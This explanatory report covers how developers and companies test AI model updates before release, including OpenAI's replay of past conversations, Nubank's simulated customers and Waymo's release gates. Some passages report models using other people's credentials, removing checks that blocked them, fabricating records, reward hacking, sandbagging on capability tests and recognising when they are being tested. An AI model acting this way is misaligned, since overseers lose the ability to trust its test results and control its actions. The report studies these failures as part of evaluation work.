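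The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. This suggests investigating when the simulation predicts a large change and otherwise relying on the old rate. A team that followed this rule would have looked into the tool results before release, though it might have wasted time on the predicted fall in made-up facts.

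Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Carrying over the old rates would probably have produced a high correlation too, because the most common misbehaviour was more than 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

The simulation's advantage over past-failure prompts is also fragile for rate forecasts. The simulation was closer in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, had given p = 0.13, and the April forecasts p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected a mistake that had put the past-failure prompts at a disadvantage, so they do not present the final figure as confirmation. They also corrected a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts that had made their own method look better. Both corrections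 weakened their results, which is a reason to trust the rest of their account.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because the replay differs from the live product, or because people's conversations change between releases. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations. This removed any difference in conversations, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the replay. To isolate the effect of the change in conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's responses to these conversations with its responses to older ones from GPT-5.2.

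The largest errors came mostly from the replay. If it had matched the live product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replay generated responses with different software from the live product, and say they have since dealt with this. As with Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, the same model behaved differently on different software.

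Using older conversations also caused errors, though smaller ones. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, although OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those weeks. The researchers had sampled from long periods for wide coverage, but now think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

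The comparison cannot reveal errors in the grading. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the real rates, so if it misses some form of deception in both, the forecast will look accurate. To detect misleading conduct, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not always show what the model is doing. False alarms also matter when failures are rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 adds 10 cases per 100,000, more than the measured rate of unsafe self-harm responses from GPT-5.4 (3.7 per 100,000). People would have to read the flagged cases to identify false alarms, which is difficult when the conversations are private.

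### Failures nobody has listed

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find new behaviours. It appeared with GPT-5.1, so no suite of past failures could have contained it, but the researchers' automated search of simulated responses would have found it before that release. However, the search was retrospective and the behaviour was fairly common, so this one case is weak evidence that the method would find subtler ones. The search only has to come across some examples to discover a behaviour, which is why the method could find calculator hacking even though its later estimate of the frequency was very inaccurate.

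A search that finds no failures still limits how common they can be. If n independent samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because at that rate the samples would have only a 5% chance of containing none. For 100,000 samples, the bound is about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day could still have about 300 failures a day.

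That bound doubles to 0.006% if the grader recognises only half of the failures. It is too low if many of the samples come from the same few users, because those samples are not independent. It also applies only to conversations like those in the sample.

Williams and colleagues use a stricter rule and happen to arrive at a similar number. They assume their search will find any new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times. To be confident of 10 occurrences, allowing for up to 10 new kinds of misbehaviour, they need to expect about 20. That is again about 0.003% of 700,000. Their search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new. The assumption that 10 occurrences are enough is untested, and could easily be wrong for a behaviour that looks harmless in each conversation.

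For rarer failures, the researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then adjusting the estimate to account for this. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a dangerous topic, and the model fails in 1% of those, or one in a million overall. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 on the topic and probably no failures. A team that collected 10,000 conversations on the topic would see about 100 failures, and could multiply that 1% failure rate by the topic's frequency of 1 in 10,000 to get the overall rate. But the team has to know which topic is dangerous and have enough recorded conversations about it.

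When no recorded conversation would trigger a failure, a team has to search for it actively. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, AI systems that repeatedly alter a task based on how a model responds. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests when its existing suite does not cover them. Because the agents search for the worst behaviour they can provoke, their results cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

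### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-5.2, using separate copies of the model to judge the transcripts.

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
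| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen ("metagaming") | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", seemed to make the conventional tests recognizable as tests. All three rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

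In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. A candidate that continues a predecessor's conversations might notice that the earlier replies do not sound like its own. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations and mentioned being in a test in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, only slightly more than the 2.2 in real use. A model could still recognise a test without mentioning it.

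The Decoder concludes that the model does not detect that it is being tested. OpenAI is more cautious and says that simulation has the same problem as fixed tests, because inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that a situation is artificial. Later models may detect replays that GPT-5.2 did not.

In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests could help OpenAI choose between two versions even though they gave the wrong failure rate.

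A developer needs to know how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, as well as how common that awareness is. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the model's system card for giving little or no information about whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, a reader cannot tell which way to adjust the safety results. A developer could find out by giving the model the same situations without the cues that reveal a test and comparing its choices.

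Awareness of being tested could also distort tests of ability. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a concern in Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities. Replaying ordinary conversations would help little here, since few of them call for the model's most dangerous skills.

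### Replaying work that uses tools

In an ordinary chat, the recorded text contains most of what the model needs. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and the candidate model will not make exactly the same calls as its predecessor. Running it on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access.

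Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex. The imitator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. If the candidate repeated a call, the imitator could return the recorded result. If the candidate tried to run a program that needed no network, the imitator could run it on the copied code.

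GPT-5.4 then compared real and simulated continuations and tried to pick out the real one. Without these aids, it mistook the simulation for the real continuation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. This result may overstate the realism, because GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, and a model may be poor at spotting its own mistakes. The researchers used only sessions for which they had the complete code. Realistic simulation would be harder where records are incomplete or the candidate takes a very different route.

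NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, on how each addition brings new sources of variation as a test expands from a model to a whole system and then to several agents. A new tool makes replay especially difficult, because conversations recorded before the tool existed contain no requests to use it.

### Privacy and public conversations

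OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it automatically removed identifying information first. The researchers excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments and Temporary Chats, which are not kept in a user's history. They published only aggregate figures.

These exclusions protect users but limit what the forecasts cover. People may well prefer a Temporary Chat for their most sensitive questions, including those about self-harm, and businesses may use the model quite differently from the public. A larger sample of the conversations OpenAI is allowed to use would not correct for these gaps.

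Outsiders have no such records, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

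An outside auditor would also lack the model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misleading conduct from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance. These results are useful for comparing several developers' models on the same conversations. But WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and nobody knows whether it predicts the behavior of other companies' models equally well. Developers may also have trained on it, since it is public.

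### One response or a whole conversation

Deployment simulation grades a single response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe that harm would be. According to Ryan, Anthropic argues that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that "handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

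Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user works through a romance scam step by step, under the pretense of helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

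Replay can partly test how a candidate model handles escalation, because a recorded conversation can already contain four escalating messages. But the old model wrote the replies to them. If the old model complied early, the candidate starts from a conversation it might have stopped. If the old model refused, the user may have left, ending the record. The candidate might instead give a partial answer that looks harmless but encourages the user to continue, and the replay would end before the user could respond.

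The two methods' rates also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's test scores whole conversations and deployment simulation scores single responses. If each response has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with five responses has a 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, chance of failing Anthropic's test. A reader who compared that with a 2% rate from deployment simulation would wrongly conclude that the model had become much worse.

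Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This does not contradict Anthropic, because most users are not trying to wear down a model's resistance, and the few who are have little effect on an average. But an average can hide harm that builds up slowly. For emotional reliance, the simulation predicted 10.6 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. The replay software may have caused the underestimate, but emotional reliance is also a behaviour in which a model's earlier replies shape what the user says next.

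Anthropic also recommends measuring needless refusals alongside harmful answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals but fail people who need support. The 20 categories in OpenAI's study don't include needless refusals, so a candidate that became far too cautious could appear to have improved. They also don't include ordinary flattery, so a replay might have revealed the April 2025 sycophancy before the release, but only if the search for new misbehaviour had flagged it as a fault.

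A simulated user may be more persistent or articulate than real people, and the designers decide how often it tries a scam, so the failure rate in these tests does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. A team could start the simulation from the opening of a recorded conversation, which would keep the situation real while the candidate model wrote every later reply. This takes several model responses per conversation instead of one, and seems most worthwhile for harms that develop over time, such as scams and emotional reliance.

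## Companies that build on models they do not control

OpenAI can replay old conversations through a new model for as long as it likes before releasing it. A company that builds a product on a model that another company runs and provides over the internet usually can't begin testing a new version until the provider offers access. The provider also decides when to withdraw the old version. The company building the product controls its own prompt, tools and tests, and sometimes the date it switches to the new version.

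### What a fixed version holds constant

Each request to a hosted model includes a model name. Some names always refer to the same version, and choosing one is called "pinning". Other names, called aliases, move to newer models automatically. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model. Google also moved the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. In October 2025, Anthropic advised customers to use aliases for experiments and specific versions for products.

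Customers can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed version.

Pinning a Claude model fixes its weights, but Anthropic can still change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each token. If a pinned model starts behaving differently, Anthropic considers an update to this infrastructure the most likely cause. Pinning would therefore not have protected customers from the serving faults of 2025.

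Providers can withdraw settings too. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature among the parameters that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects for every model. Newer Claude models already accepted only the default value. A team that tested its old model at temperature zero therefore can't test the replacement under the same conditions.

A pinned version lasts only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as its Codex models. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. GPT-5 had six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026, but GPT-4.1 had three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals tool to close on 30 November 2026,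 so customers who kept their tests there had to move them just before GPT-5's shutdown. A company would do better to keep its tests somewhere it controls.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Google has sometimes forwarded such requests to another model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began routing all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October. A company that had pinned 3.7 then got a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party tracker, lists a plan to forward requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash from 1 December.

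When a request fails, the company at least learns that its model is gone. Forwarding requests to another model keeps the product running, which is probably what the maker of a recipe app wants, but it would leave a service that answers questions about medicines running on a model nobody there had tested. For high-risk uses, an error seems the better default, provided the product has a fallback, such as passing the user to a person.

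### Early research on changing models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Its best-known result, cited in *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), is that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed what these tests measured. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code itself was correct. In another test, on recognising prime numbers, every number was prime. The March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", so a change in the model's usual answer looked like a loss of ability. They were right that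 the results did not show a less capable model, but the new formatting would still have broken a product that ran GPT-4's code automatically.

In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) studied how model updates affected prompts for detecting toxic comments. They argued that regression testing needs to change for LLM APIs because people disagree about the right answers, small changes in a prompt's wording affect the results, and the same prompt can produce different outputs. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent regressions during model development by training an adapter. It reduced negative flips, cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. A provider could use this method, but its customers would need access to the model's weights.

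Later work has focused on telling versions apart and deciding whether to accept them. Chishti and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to base version numbers on "behavioural fingerprints", compact records of how a model responds across many tasks. This works best for developers who control their own versions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) covers language models that suggest how to recover from faults in industrial plants. Vyas, Gill and colleagues recommend logging the model's identifier with every decision and replaying recorded faults after every update. A separate program checks whether each proposed action is acceptable, so a sound answer still passes if its wording changes. They also advise checking the output format strictly, because they expect updates to break the format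 more often than the reasoning.

### Contracts, risk groups and gates

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers set their own conditions for accepting an update in a production contract, which defines what the model must do in a particular product, with measurable thresholds. The team groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A compatibility gate then compares the scores with the contract and sends any violation for review before the company adopts the update.

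One example is an assistant that writes code for servers. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, including some mandatory ones. All of its structured output must use the correct format, and none of its code may violate the security rules. The team runs each test several times and records the prompt and model version with the results. If a group of tests fails, the team can change the prompt or workflow, or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

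Requiring zero violations before adopting an update is a sensible rule, although a model that passes sixty tests could still have a violation rate of about 5%. The rule also works only if the company can choose whether to adopt the update. If the provider changes the serving code or forwards requests to another model, the update has already reached users, so the same tests can only detect problems after the fact. The company then needs a fallback that it has tested in advance, ideally from another provider.

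To try out the idea, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 programming prompts covering authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, by hand through Claude's website. Outputs for authentication and database tasks remained stable, but those for tasks involving JSON, a standard data format, changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Haiku 3.5 filled in JSON that three newer models left empty because of security concerns.

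This supports testing formats separately, but it is weak evidence for the framework as a whole. Chishti and colleagues call the work exploratory and acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition. They report results for each group but no overall score, so the experiment does not show that an average would have hidden the failures. Moving from Haiku to the larger Opus is also a change of product rather than a routine update, and the website did not let them fix the exact version or settings.

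They also found that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed one test the next, which they take as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Chance is at least as good an explanation. If Sonnet 4 wrote a passing function 80% of the time, it would pass on the first day and fail on the second 16% of the time without any change, and using 25 prompts gave this many opportunities to happen.

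### A better average and a failed category

Suppose a bank's support assistant runs on a hosted model that the provider will retire in 60 days. The bank tests the recommended replacement on 1,000 cases.

| Kind of request | Cases | Required | Old model passes | New model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 600 | 85% | 528 (88%) | 558 (93%) |
| Changes to an account | 300 | 90% | 273 (91%) | 282 (94%) |
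| Lost or stolen cards | 100 | 98% | 99 (99%) | 94 (94%) |
| All | 1,000 | None | 900 (90%) | 934 (93.4%) |

The average rises by 3.4 points, but the new model fails the lost-card requirement, so the gate blocks it. The failure is unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that truly handled 98% of these cases would score 94 or lower only about 1.5% of the time.

The new model makes 39 fewer mistakes on ordinary requests and five more on lost cards, so it is the better model unless a lost-card mistake does more than 7.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one (39 ÷ 5). The bank will probably conclude that it does, since a thief may be using the card. Setting the threshold in advance means the bank makes this judgement before anyone sees an average that might sway them.

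The bank could send lost-card requests to a fixed menu that blocks the card without a language model, and use the new model for the rest. It could instead revise the prompt and rerun all 1,000 cases, since fixing one category may cause failures in another. The bank can keep the old model for at most 60 days, so the fallback must be ready by then.

A hundred lost-card cases is also too few, because a model that truly handles only 96% of such cases correctly would still reach the 98% threshold about 23% of the time. The bank should give this category far more tests than its share of ordinary requests would suggest.

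Risk categories differ by product. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. An assistant for clinical research software could give correct medical advice and still fail, because it is meant only to explain the software.

### Nubank's simulated customers

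Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, screens new versions of its support agents with simulated customers before real customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank used this method on an agent for card deliveries and on its successor, which handles a wider range of card requests. Most of the paper's contributors work at Nubank, but two work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, the simulator.

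Snowglobe starts with a description of the agent and its tools, and can also use past conversations. It plans a range of situations and styles, then has a language model play each customer. Unlike a recorded customer, the simulated one reacts to what the agent writes. When the agent uses a tool, such as one that looks up a delivery, Snowglobe intercepts the call and generates a fictional result in the right format. These results have to be consistent with one another, so a card in transit should not be shown as delivered a moment later without a reason.

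Nubank's team first runs the version in use through the simulator. For each proposed change, the team decides what should improve and what result would justify a live trial, then runs the changed version with the same simulator settings. A language model grades the conversations. Versions that pass become eligible for an A/B test with real customers, and the rest go back for revision.

Generating a batch of 100 simulated conversations took less than 10 minutes on average. A batch that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a fault that affects 3% of simulated conversations. The screening found failed tool calls and a serving setup that lacked a tool-call parser, the component that turns the model's text into instructions for a tool. It also showed that several plausible revisions of the card-management agent were worse than the version they started from.

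| Version | Change | Unnecessary transfers to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 22.4% |
| 2 | Version 1 with prompt and tool rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 3 | Version 1 with a different architecture | 28.8% |
| 4 | Version 3 with prompt and tool rules revised by hand | 34.0% |
| 5 | Original architecture, with the prompt revised using simulated examples | 16.0% |

Alcobaça and colleagues do not give the number of conversations behind these percentages. If it was 250 per version, as in their tests of the delivery agent, a gap as large as the one between versions 1 and 5 would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and one as large as the rise to 34.0% less than 1% of the time. The simulation therefore gave stronger evidence against the hand-revised versions than it gave that version 5 was an improvement.

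A team should also count needed transfers that the agent didn't make, because an agent that never transferred anybody would score a perfect 0% on this measure.

Nubank spent an average of 21.2 days on each of 10 versions of the delivery agent and 4.4 days on each of the five versions above. Alcobaça and colleagues present this as 4.8 times faster iteration. Simulation probably saved time, but the newer agent started with the older one's prompts and tools, and the 4.4-day average includes versions that failed the screening.

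### How realistic the simulation was

In tests of the delivery agent, Snowglobe's simulated customers typically wrote 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. Almost a quarter of real conversations contained only one customer message, and a vague one-line complaint may be harder to handle than a full explanation. The simulated conversations also stopped at eight customer messages, so they could not reveal problems that develop later. Seven experts who tried to tell 50 real conversations from 50 simulated ones were right 77% of the time.

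A simulator can still be useful if it puts versions in the right order. Nubank had already released four versions of the delivery agent, and Snowglobe ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. Alcobaça and colleagues call the correlation between simulated and real scores high (0.74), but with only four versions, a random ordering would do at least this well one time in six. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last, so the planning in Snowglobe seems to help.

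The invented tool results limit what Nubank can learn before a live trial. If the agent orders a replacement card, the simulator reports success, but the bank's real system might be slow, reject the request or send two cards. The simulation doesn't test for these problems or check that necessary records persist after the conversation ends. Conventional software tests, run alongside the simulation, could cover some of this without involving customers.

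### What the live trials added

In the first live test, Nubank compared the new card-management agent with the old delivery agent. The self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers finished their business without asking for a person, rose by 4.9 percentage points. The net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who are negative about it, rose by 36.69 points.

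Customers evidently preferred the new agent, but the test does not show how much of the improvement came from simulation, because the two agents differed in their capabilities as well as in how Nubank had developed them. To isolate the simulator's contribution, Nubank would need a second team to develop the same agent without it.

Nubank next looked for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, to replace GPT-5.2 in the same agent. It screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, which would have been impractical with live customers. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with reasoning switched on, despite one very poor result.

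| Failures in simulation | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right input | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Retrieving information | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

As in the earlier banking example, the average alone would have been misleading. The mean failure rate is 17.2% for GPT-5.2 and 20.9% for Qwen3.5, so a team that looked only at the mean would have rejected Qwen3.5, a promising candidate. The separate results pointed to a single weakness, retrieval, and Nubank worked on the prompt until retrieval failures fell. Alcobaça and colleagues do not report by how much.

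In the live test that followed, the self-service rate with Qwen3.5 was 8.82 points higher than with the previous model, and the slowest responses became about 25% faster. The net promoter score fell by 1.21 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

None of these measures shows how often the agent still failed to retrieve information. A customer who gets a confident but wrong delivery date may leave satisfied without asking for a person, and Nubank would count that session as a success. There is therefore no published live result for the weakness that stood out in simulation. Nubank could measure this by grading a sample of live conversations with the same test it used in the simulation.

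Vyas and colleagues point out that an open-weight model on a company's own machines changes only when the company updates it, so no provider can retire it or forward its requests to another model. But the company also has to maintain the serving software. The provider of a hosted model would normally handle faults like the missing tool-call parser that Nubank caught.

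## Waymo's software releases and the school-bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far more control over its updates than a bank that rents a language model, because it writes the driving software, owns every car that uses it and decides when each car gets a new version. Even so, a version it released in August 2025 made some cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo installed a fix that November, and a year later the US vehicle safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

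### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo makes a new readiness decision whenever it changes the software, the vehicle or the conditions its cars drive in. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company delays any change it has not shown to be ready. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve acceptance criteria behind the decision. Some concern the company's own processes, such as whether engineers have dealt with every reported bug. Five relate most directly to how the cars behave on the road.

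| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Responses to other people's dangerous moves, compared with a model of an attentive human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| Rules of the road | Scores on groups of scenarios, and how often the cars break the most important rules |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops and delays to other vehicles, compared with target rates |
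| Field safety | New risks that appear in service, and whether to suspend some or all of it |

Waymo's evidence about a candidate release comes from simulation, closed tracks and public roads, and includes driving by earlier releases that behave similarly enough to be relevant. Each testing method has an owner, who recommends targets before the evaluation begins and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, a group of executives, then decides on the release. It also sets how many miles the fleet may drive with the new version, in which cities, and how quickly the version rolls out across the fleet. A separate team writes the safety case for this process and looks for weaknesses in it.

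No criterion automatically outranks the others. A single event has sometimes blocked a release, but Favarò and colleagues say that an unacceptable risk rarely shows up in one failing measure. This leaves a lot to the board's judgement. Because they publish no numerical targets, an outsider can't tell whether a release met every target or the board accepted a poor result. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready. Still, a named body is responsible for each of Waymo's releases, whereas OpenAI has never said who approved the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

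### From a crash to a simulation

Waymo bases some of its simulations on moments when a test driver took the wheel. It simulates the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened, and keeps the situation as a test for later software, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). For 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, Waymo counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects, 29 of which happened only in these simulations.

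Waymo also tests its software on crashes between human drivers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), which Waymo first released in 2022, started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs and vehicle data recorders. The researchers then replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. They timed its approach so that it met the other road user where the original driver had, but otherwise let it drive as it normally would, without speeding even if the original driver had.

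After the researchers excluded heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph and places that had changed, they had 91 drivers to replace in 72 crashes. In 52 cases the software replaced the driver whose surprising move had started the conflict, and it never caused the crash. In the other 39 it had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 20 of those crashes by ordinary careful driving, and in three another vehicle hit its car from behind. The remaining 16 required hard braking or swerving.

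For those 16, the researchers compared the software with NIEON, a model of a human driver who is "non-impaired" and has "eyes on the conflict". NIEON's reactions are based on data from attentive drivers in crashes and near-crashes, but no real driver is attentive all the time. The model is also scored on the best of three responses: braking alone, braking while swerving left, or braking while swerving right.

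| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Avoided with pedestrians, cyclists or head-on traffic (7) | 7 | 7 |
| Avoided at intersections (9) | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software avoided every crash that NIEON avoided, and two more. If both were equally good, one or the other would come out ahead in both of those crashes by chance half the time. The injury results are more persuasive. In all six crashes that at least one of them failed to avoid, the estimated risk of serious injury was lower with Waymo's software. By chance, one or the other would come out ahead in all six only about 3% of the time.

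The NIEON model takes over at the moment of conflict, at the Waymo car's speed, so the comparison measures how well the software reacts, not whether it was driving too fast. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model of an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that model also started at the car's own speed, the comparison cannot show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed there.

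Waymo tests each candidate software release in simulation on a library of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the scenarios are drawn from human crashes, Waymo's own driving and experts' ideas about what could go wrong. Staff act out many of them on a test track, record what the sensors pick up, and then run the release on the recordings. Computer-generated sensor data has replaced some of the recordings. Staff also run further track tests to check that the simulator's results match a real car's.

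Waymo compares a candidate software release with NIEON, its model of an unimpaired human driver who always watches the road. The release has to do at least as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios, such as conflicts with cyclists, but not in every scenario. The scenario library does not reflect how often each situation arises, so the results cannot be used to predict a crash rate. It also covers only conflicts that other road users start, so these tests would not catch a Waymo car driving past a stopped school bus.

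### Road users who do not react

A recording shows how other people responded to the original driver, and they might have reacted differently to the new software. The simplest approach is to have them repeat their recorded movements. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), a study based on past crashes, does this with the other vehicle.

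Suppose a recording shows a Waymo car driving at 30 mph with another car 25 metres behind it, and neither brakes. In simulation, the new software detects a hazard and brakes fairly hard, at 4 m/s². If the car behind keeps to its recorded path, it hits the Waymo car about three and a half seconds later, still at 30 mph. A real driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard would stop five metres short. A team that trusted the simulation might reject the better release because of a crash that would not have happened.

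Simulated drivers who react can cause the opposite error. If they always brake in time, the simulation misses crashes that distracted drivers would cause. Short simulations reduce both errors because other people have less time to act differently, but they leave out later events. Scanlon and colleagues add that their reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, which can block an escape route or lead to a second crash, and did not vary the other drivers' behaviour.

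A stopped school bus is easier to test with a replay, because it stays where it is whatever the Waymo car does. The replay can show fairly reliably whether the car waits, but not whether a child would have stepped in front of the car.

### The August 2025 release

Most of what the public knows about the fault comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A software recall is a formal report of a safety defect and its remedy, and it doesn't require cars to go back to a garage. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected cars when it filed this report.

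| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo's release introduces the fault; most of the fleet has it by mid-September |
| 22 September | First failure that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a news report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the usual release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix across the fleet |
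| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall, which Waymo files on 10 December |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after a remote worker's mistake |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

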